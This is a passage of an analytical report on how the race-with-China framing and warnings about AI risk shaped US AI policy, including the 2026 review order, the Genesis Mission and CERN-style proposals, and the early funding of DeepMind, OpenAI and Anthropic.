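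The evidence for Sacks's call is stronger, since a senior White House official and others described it to Politico. But these sources were not neutral, because the call had caught some of the staff working on the order off guard.

Companies also wanted different things. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a voluntary review, while some industry officials asked for a 14-day limit. Lobbying of this kind explains a shorter review better than no review at all.

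The danger of losing to China was one of the arguments Sacks made to Trump, so Trump's stated reason and the lobbying were not really separate explanations. Sacks made the argument in a private call, where he did not need a public excuse, so he presumably thought it would persuade Trump. Trump gave the same reason to reporters later that morning. This sequence is the best evidence in the episode that the race frame influenced the decision.

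But Sacks made several arguments to a president who was already sympathetic. One person told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the complaint that a voluntary review might become compulsory could have been enough. There is no way to test whether the order would still have been delayed if China had not come up on the call.

The decision to sign is harder to explain by the race with China, whose position had barely changed in twelve days. Although a shorter review would use up less of the American lead, in WIRED's account Trump approved the order because he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. WIRED doesn't describe anyone estimating the lead.

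The White House then promoted the order in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), saying it would strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States the global leader in AI. Staying ahead was thus the stated reason for both cancelling the order and signing almost the same text. It can explain the different decisions only if something else, such as the length of the review or the companies' consent, also changed.

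The race frame probably helped Sacks win a twelve-day delay. It may also have contributed to the shorter review, although companies' complaints that 90 days was too burdensome would be enough to explain the cut. The decision to delay was about competing with China, but it also held up talks with the Chinese government. Bessent wanted to explore a similar arrangement for advanced AI with China, and those talks were on hold until the administration had settled its policy at home.

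### Reviews, export controls and a secret framework

The postponement had little effect on releases. Both versions of the order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review, so signing on May 21 would have set a deadline of July 20 instead of August 1. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, before either deadline, and worked closely with the government beforehand anyway, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

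Export controls slowed deployment much more. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The order had not removed the department's power to do this, because its ban on compulsory licensing covers only its own section on reviews, and another section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. The department withdrew the controls after Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen security.

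The administration had hesitated over a voluntary review because of China, yet within a month it had taken two leading American models off the market. This suggests that fear of losing the lead did not stop officials from imposing a much more abrupt delay when they saw an immediate danger. It does not mean that the security frame had replaced the race frame, because keeping a powerful model away from foreigners can fit both.

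The administration finished the review framework in early August and showed it to companies, but had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. That is close to what Sacks had warned of in May, although developers could still legally decline to take part.

According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers only the most advanced closed models that pose a national security risk. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and so excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Two other reported requirements could slow companies more than the 30-day limit suggests. Companies must submit models that are nearly ready to launch, so they have less of their own testing left to do during the government's review. They must also limit their employees' access to the model during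 the review, which could slow development as well as release, since AI companies use their newest models to write code and do research.

The administration also drafted a separate order that went further. It would create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, meaning an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its own members, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. The order has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Officials had circulated the draft only inside the government, so the president did not have to explain a cancelled ceremony.

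## AI as a national project like the Manhattan Project

Treating AI as a national project gives a government more control than calling it a race. The government chooses a goal, sets a budget and puts someone in charge, and it can stop when it reaches the goal or decides the goal was a mistake. When officials call AI a race, they have to respond to whatever their rivals do, and they can't stop the race alone because the rivals may keep going.

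People who disagree about how fast AI should be developed can still support a national project. Those who want to go faster may want wartime levels of funding and priority access to scarce chips. Those who fear losing control of AI may want a single organisation because governments could inspect it and shut it down more easily than a dozen competing companies. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was familiar in the industry before officials took it up. Sam Altman used the phrase in 2015 when he proposed what became OpenAI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that the American government would end up running an AGI project.

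### How the bomb project and Apollo ended

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and the US Army took charge of the American effort in 1942. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the American work continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

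Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left in December 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This is one man's memory of a conversation forty years earlier, so it is weak evidence of official policy.

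The war with Japan is a simpler explanation for why the project continued. The committee overseeing it had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943, when it still feared a German bomb. The money already spent also made the project harder to stop. In March 1945, Roosevelt's adviser James Byrnes warned him that the cost was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Roosevelt could have ended the project, but by then he had reasons to finish it that were unrelated to Germany. A president running an AGI project might also have other reasons to continue if China turned out to be further behind than expected.

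Apollo ended differently. It was also part of a race, but everyone could see when the United States had won. In 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. NASA's spending peaked at 4.4 percent of the federal budget in 1966 and had fallen to 2.3 percent by 1969, the year of the first landing. By 1966, NASA had paid for much of the expensive construction, and the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for money. In 1970, NASA cancelled three planned landings.

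AGI would be harder to recognise. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, points out that reaching orbit and landing on the Moon gave the public a sense of closure, whereas researchers don't agree on what AGI is or whether anyone can build it. A project to build AGI could therefore continue, as the bomb project did, even if its leaders meant to stop once they reached AGI.

A national AI project that matched the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme as a share of the economy would now cost more than $120 billion in its peak year. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2009 that each programme cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output in its peak year.

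### The commission's call for an AGI programme

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build AGI (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). The commission wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which means suppliers must fill those orders first. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had obtained a similar top rating for it in 1942.

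The recommendation had few of the other features of a project. It did not specify a budget, a leader or conditions for stopping, and Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted the lack of specific investment strategies. The goal was also unclear, because the commission defined AGI in a single sentence both as AI that is "as good as or better than" people in all areas of thinking and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first definition but not the second.

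The commission's evidence that China was trying to build AGI was even weaker. Its full 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, in the passages that recommended building it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but nothing in the report supports that claim. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, explained to Axios (2025) that he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead.

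Preparing for a surprise can be sensible when evidence arrives late, but if a lack of evidence is treated as a reason to hurry, no discovery about China could justify slowing down. The missile gap was different because analysts had made an estimate of Soviet missiles that photographs could correct.

Kuiken also said that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were "all contracts with industry". Companies such as DuPont built and ran the bomb factories, but the government owned the factories and decided what happened to the bombs. AI companies own their models and have their own investors and customers, so if the government signed contracts with them and later changed its mind, they could carry on without its money. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

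Congress did not create the programme, but in the defence law of December 2025 it told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must meet quarterly and report by January 31, 2027 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). It has to forecast progress towards AGI, study what rivals are doing, and write policies for adopting advanced AI and limiting its risks. It has no staff or budget of its own. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign as of June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, which was due by April 1.

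Some members of Congress remained interested. Nineteen months after the commission's report, Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed only that the Pentagon assess the value of a centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI. The assessment would cover the questions the commission had left open: the chain of command, the staff and money required, protection against spies, and plans for emergencies.

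### Whether rivals would sabotage an AGI project

An openly announced bid for AGI might also provoke an attack, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt and Wang had both earlier urged Washington to spend more on AI to compete with China.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that an American bid for AGI would probably end in sabotage or escalate into war. If the United States succeeded, it might gain permanent dominance over China. If it lost control of what it built, everyone might die. China would have reason to prevent both outcomes, and its options would range from stealing secrets and corrupting training runs to attacking power stations or bombing data centres. A huge facility in the desert would be easy to find and hard to protect. A Chinese bid would probably end the same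 way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to recognise it and refrain from bidding for dominance, while still competing in chips and the military use of AI.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that rivals might not be able to tell how close a project was to superintelligence, so a government might attack too late, or attack a project that posed no danger. The forecaster Peter Wildeford said there was no clear line that would trigger sabotage. Developers can also keep copies of a model elsewhere and resume training, so an attack might delay them by only months, at the risk of war with a nuclear power.

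These are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would reliably prevent superintelligence, but they are weaker evidence that an AGI project would be safe. China might strike because it was unsure how close the Americans were. If sabotage might fail, China's leaders would also have more reason to speed up their own work. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that an American project could cause the conflict it was supposed to win.

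It is less clear how much the name matters. Chinese officials who feared superintelligence would have reason to fear OpenAI's data centres even if no American had mentioned the Manhattan Project. But a government that compares its programme to the atomic bomb tells rivals that it expects a weapon, or something as decisive as one, whereas a company building a large model may only want customers.

### The Genesis Mission

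President Trump used the comparison a year after the commission, but for a different goal. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order he signed on November 24, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order begins with America's race for technological dominance, but its subject is the use of AI in science, and it never mentions AGI. It directs the Department of Energy, which grew partly out of the Manhattan Project, to combine its supercomputers, government data and AI models into one platform. Researchers would use it to test hypotheses and automate experiments.

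Genesis resembles a project more than the commission's proposal did. The order gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, became the mission's director. In the department's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), officials promised to double the productivity and impact of American research. But there is no agreed way to measure that, so it will be hard to tell whether the mission has succeeded. The department must update its list of challenges every year, and the order sets no end date.

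It also provided no money, and seven of its clauses make the work subject to available funds. In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that this would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

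| Money | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Order of November 2025 | None | — |
| Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Existing agencies, including the NSF and NASA |
| Commitments from industry | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help |
| White House request for an AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Money moved from other programmes; both chambers rejected it |
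| Senate draft for Genesis-related work, 2027 | Up to about $468 million | Congress; not yet law in late November 2026 |

The industry figure overstates the cash involved. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that Microsoft's $60 million, for example, consists of $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years and $20 million for engineering and other support. The credits help scientists who could not otherwise afford them, but they probably cost Microsoft less than their list price and may win it customers.

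The rejected request was mainly for three new supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and the upgrades they needed. The Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories had announced all three in October 2025, a month before the order. Argonne planned to put 100,000 Nvidia chips in Solstice, a very large number for a public laboratory but fewer than Elon Musk's company xAI was already using in Memphis. In July 2025, Congress had given the department $150 million for a predecessor to the platform, which would prepare scientific data for AI and start work on models for science.

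Sources disagree about where the $1.2 billion would come from. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, traces it to money that Congress had approved for hydrogen energy under President Biden. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes it as a transfer from the department's Office of Science, which the White House wanted to cut by 13 percent. Either way, the White House was asking to move money, and the House chose to give the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the request and the new AI office nothing. House appropriators still supported Genesis, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, but they asked for more detail about its costs.

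By October 2026, the department had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The twelve largest awards that month totaled $159 million, or about $13 million each (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). The department had also unveiled the platform, though Gil said that preparing government data for AI still required a huge effort. "We are limited by funding," he told Wilkinson (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). He also disputed reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

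Genesis may speed up the use of AI in laboratories. It has probably done little to speed up the development of frontier models, because the companies that build them spend far more each year than the whole mission has received.

### A CERN for AI

Other people prefer to compare a national or international AI project to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. They shared the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone, and a council of member governments controls the budget. The psychologist Gary Marcus called for an AI version in 2017 because he thought university laboratories were too small to solve the hardest problems and companies were too focused on products.

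The most cautious version would give one international body a monopoly on developing advanced AI. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a body, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Governments would stop everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power. With no rivals, the consortium could spend as long as it needed on safety.

This plan would depend mostly on the ban. A shared laboratory that opened while companies continued their own work would be one more competitor, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues an extra competitor often makes a disaster more likely. CERN is a good precedent for sharing costs but offers little help with enforcing a monopoly, because it never had to stop anyone else from building an accelerator. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas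 a body meant to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would have to keep many of its results secret.

European leaders have used the same comparison in trying to catch up in AI. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for giant computing centres where European scientists and companies could train very large models. She described the partnership behind it as "akin to a CERN for AI". The Commission's first contribution to the fund was to come from existing programmes. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had estimated that a serious CERN for AI would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. In November 2025, the Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot for the European AI research body that von der Leyen had promised to model on CERN.

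### Whether the comparison brought in money

The call for an AGI programme produced a committee without a budget. Genesis is a harder case because about 15 agencies committed funds to AI that they might otherwise have spent on other research. Those choices matter to the scientists who lost out on funding. *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that Democrats said the administration's talk of a golden age masked damage to American science.

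But the president's authority can explain most of that movement. Agencies answer to the White House, and an order with deadlines would have led them to support Genesis whether or not it mentioned the Manhattan Project. Companies also had reason to offer computing to a government that buys their products and regulates them.

Congress is a better test of the comparison, because the White House had to persuade it. Congress's own commission invoked the Manhattan Project in 2024 and the president did so in 2025, but both chambers still refused the $1.2 billion. The comparison may have helped to win the smaller sum in the Senate draft, although senators who wanted more AI in science could have supported that anyway. The plans for the machines and the platform predate the Manhattan Project label. Temporary funding for the department runs out on December 11, 2026. Even if Congress approves the full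 Senate amount, it will be less than half of one percent of the annual cost of a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

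## How warnings about AI helped found and fund AI companies

Warnings about AI have attracted private money from the start, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project brought little new public money into the field. Anyone who warns that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone is also saying that it may soon be powerful. An engineer or investor who believes this may decide to help build it, for profit or to make sure someone careful builds it first.

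In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for about two decades that AI could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the London company DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The early history of these companies supports much of what Altman wrote, though he had reason to needle a prominent critic.

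### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg was worried about AI before he had a company. On Halloween 2009, he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people in London and ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) described the scenario two days later. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

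Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis speaking that August at a conference on San Francisco Bay. Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference, where Hassabis and Legg had a chance to pitch to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Yudkowsky had also inspired one of DeepMind's founders and influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, according to *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025). But Yudkowsky had originally wanted to hasten superintelligence, so Thiel could have learned from him that AI mattered without sharing his later fears.

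Fear explains less about why Hassabis built AI. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he sees himself as a pure scientist and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein, so he would have had reason to build AI even if nobody had warned about it. Building it first also offered some control over its use. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders persuaded it to agree to an ethics board.

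### Altman's emails to Musk

Before Altman proposed building AI, he considered whether anyone could stop it. In February 2015, he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On May 25, he told Elon Musk that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange.

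Even if nobody could stop AI, another well-funded laboratory might make it arrive sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Altman did not mention this possibility in his email. Musk replied that Altman's proposal was "probably worth a conversation".

The two men had also been planning an open letter calling for regulation. In June, Altman suggested publishing it only after the new laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would then support it, and Musk agreed. The plan may have been good tactics, but it put building ahead of regulation.

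Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, feared that one company would control AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk in a 2017 email that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and they objected to a structure that could have given Musk the same power. The email is among the court exhibits in The Tech Emails Files.

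Fear of DeepMind also led the founders to promise more money. In November 2015, Musk said they needed to announce much more than $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and proposed $1 billion. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The announcement was meant to recruit researchers, but neither draft of its opening mentioned extinction or any other catastrophe. Both promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free of any duty to make money, and said that its power should not rest with a few people. This seems to have persuaded some recruits. Brockman reported that one candidate, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in stock, was close to accepting much less. Openness also helped recruitment. When a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research could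 increase the danger, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In a 2023 interview, he said the group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scaling them up would not be enough to make them safe. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

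Anthropic explained in 2023 that it builds large models because some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems, and researchers need access to those systems to study them. The company also hoped to influence how others behaved. Both aims require Anthropic to keep up with its rivals, which adds to the competition that worried its founders.

Hassabis was an early investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced*, even though he ran DeepMind, a competing laboratory. OpenAI's founders had feared DeepMind as a rival, and concern about how OpenAI would handle its models helped lead to Anthropic's founding. OpenAI and Anthropic were each partly a response to people who had also talked about safety.

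### Investing to make AI safer

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic because he thought AI was a threat. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". His fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He led Anthropic's first round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

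This strategy could give Tallinn influence, but it could not easily slow AI development. If other investors would have supplied the money anyway, his investment changed who owned the shares but not the pace of the work; otherwise, it sped up the work. Tallinn now says the plan failed, and he complains about people who worry about AI privately but avoid acting publicly.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) faced the same choice in 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and the foundation said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. But $10 million a year was about a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017, so the money probably mattered too. Personal ties may also have influenced the grant. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who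 then worked at OpenAI.

### The 2017 pitch to American officials

Altman also reportedly used fear of a rival to ask for government money. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that, in meetings with American intelligence officials from 2017 on, he claimed that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars so that OpenAI could keep up. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, he said "I've heard things" when officials asked for his source. An official who looked into the claim found no such project and called the claim a sales pitch.

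China did publish its plan to lead the world in AI that year, so Altman may have been exaggerating a real ambition. Altman did not get the billions, so the episode is better evidence that he expected the story to raise money than that it raised any.

Sam Altman reportedly stressed national competition when he talked about AI to officials, but danger and international coordination when he talked to people worried about safety (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). The plan to build AGI at OpenAI stayed the same, which suggests that he was fitting his description of AI to the audience.

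The same year, OpenAI's leaders considered using rivalry more directly. Under what staff called the "countries plan", Brockman discussed playing governments, including China and Russia, against each other, for example by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would need to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

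### An essay that became an investment fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was close, that most people had not noticed, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. At about the same time, he launched a hedge fund with the same name. On a podcast, he said an investor might make 100 times their money if markets suddenly took AGI seriously.

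Goldman (2025) writes in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund reinforced each other. Some safety researchers felt he had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. His case is a clear example of the mechanism Anthis and colleagues proposed, in which a warning loses its call for regulation as it spreads.

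It is less clear how much money the essay itself brought in. Graham Duncan, an experienced investor, found it "provocative" and invested his own money in the fund. But Aschenbrenner had reportedly met two of the fund's first backers before he published it, Patrick Collison in 2021 and Nat Friedman in 2023, and might have won their support without it. Early profits then gave other investors a reason to join even if they did not believe in superintelligence.

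The fund had grown to more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and to more than $20 billion before a crash in July 2026, when the bets it had made on AI shares with borrowed money lost money. It then sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel to repay lenders. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put the fund's size at more than $10 billion on November 19, 2026, including about $5 billion in Anthropic.

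Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September, so it must have multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold in the first half. Aschenbrenner has not become more cautious about AI. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 in a letter dated November 24, though the fund was temporarily closed to new investors.

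The fund's effect on the pace of AI is smaller than these sums suggest. When the fund buys Intel shares from another shareholder, Intel receives nothing, although a higher share price can make it cheaper for Intel to raise money later. An investment in Anthropic can pay for computing directly, but the $5 billion is the stake's estimated value, not the amount Anthropic received. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, told Goldman that a fund this large was "meaningfully providing capital" and that promoting a race to AGI could make one happen. American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so the essay probably did more to spread the race frame than to increase AI funding.

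### The argument that warnings are advertising

The industry critic O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people fit to prevent it, which helps justify enormous investment and little regulation. Investors may overlook a company's lack of profits if it is building humanity's last invention. He adds that forecasts of AGI within five to 20 years are near enough to attract money but distant enough to postpone accountability. The technology writer Brian Merchant similarly describes "AGI" as a tool for marketing, recruitment and attracting investment.

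O'Sullivan's examples show more clearly that companies profit from talk of powerful AI than that they profit from talk of danger. He attributes Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI to belief in world-changing AI, but he also notes that Microsoft put OpenAI's models into many of its products, so an ordinary search for profit would explain the investment. An investor who hears that AGI is near already has a reason to buy, and hearing that it might kill everyone hardly adds another. The danger seems to have mattered most to people such as Tallinn and Musk, and to foundations.

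He also argues that this talk keeps regulation light, while complaining that it led governments to aim their strictest requirements at the most powerful models. Both can happen, but the second would be an odd result if the talk were meant as advertising. A milder version of the argument is that companies prefer to discuss distant reforms. In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper proposing to rethink everything from taxes to the length of the workday in preparation for superintelligence. Critics called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

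Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, write that alarming claims by Musk, Altman, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen bring attention, political power and venture capital. They make this claim in their introduction and base it on other writers' work, since their review examined how papers define AI and its risks. Andreessen is also a poor example, because his firm financed the campaign against SB 1047, a California safety bill that they attribute to this kind of alarm.

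Many people who warn about AI have little to gain financially from doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Advocacy groups do raise donations with their warnings, but few of their donors hope for a financial return. These cases show that many warnings are sincere, and some of the people behind the 2023 extinction statement were probably sincere too. Sincere warnings may still do harm, because investors can respond to a sincere forecast as readily as to a cynical one.

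Lobbying is better evidence that companies don't welcome these warnings. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda", according to Transformer. Companies would have less need to spend this money if the warnings mainly helped them. Still, a company could benefit from the prestige of building a momentous technology while opposing any law that treated that technology as dangerous.

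### What would have happened without the warnings

In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) lists the money that donors and investors worried about AI risk gave to AI companies, and asks what would have happened without it. The amounts were small compared with later commercial investment.

| Recipient | Main source | Amount | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
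| OpenAI's nonprofit, from 2015 | Musk, Open Philanthropy and others | About $135 million | Often concern about AI |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Tallinn and others | $124 million | Largely concern about AI |
| Anthropic, 2022 | The cryptocurrency company FTX | $500 million | Concern about AI and profit |
| OpenAI, from 2019 | Microsoft | $13 billion | Commercial |
| Anthropic, from 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion at first | Commercial |

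But the smaller sums came first, when an AGI company had few other sources of funding. Donors paid for the early work at OpenAI that led to GPT-2, which appeared in February 2019, five months before Microsoft first invested. The prospect of commercial returns better explains why Microsoft wanted to invest in OpenAI once it had succeeded than why OpenAI existed at all.

Judging by its rivals' work, someone else would probably have done much of DeepMind's research. Google started its own deep learning team, Google Brain, in 2011. In 2013 it bought a small company that Hinton had founded with two students, after an auction in which Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu also bid. Facebook opened an AI laboratory the same year under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed warnings of extinction. In early 2016, Brockman told Musk that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one researcher about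 $1.25 million a year. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT and most later language models.

The companies that warnings about AI helped found probably did not start the rapid growth in computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In 2010, DeepMind was a new company with few staff, and OpenAI did not exist. A better explanation is that researchers learned to train neural networks on chips designed for video games, as Hinton and his students did in 2012 to win a major image recognition contest. The largest systems of the next few years came from DeepMind, which built programs that played Go, but also from Google, which built a translation system.

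This evidence is weaker for the years after 2018. Google had the transformer, the chips and the money, but OpenAI put more effort into scaling up language models and released ChatGPT while Google was still holding back a similar chatbot. Without OpenAI, companies might have released such models a year or more later, although nobody can estimate the delay with much confidence. Developers could have made up some of the lost time because computing power gets cheaper. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a training run that starts two years late costs about 43 percent less.

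## How AI companies justify release dates and stopping rules

Companies set the pace of AI most directly when they choose a release date or stop a training run. In early 2023, Google and Microsoft each released a chatbot despite warnings from people who had examined it. AI companies have also written rules for when they would slow down. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both made some of their rules depend on what their rivals do.

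### Google's "code red"

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, years before ChatGPT, but considered it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, from 9to5Google, cites a Times report from the next month that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai was moving teams onto new AI products. According to Fortune's *Google’s search dominance made it complacent* (2023), Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase himself, though he did not deny that someone had, so the reassignments are better evidence of urgency than the phrase.

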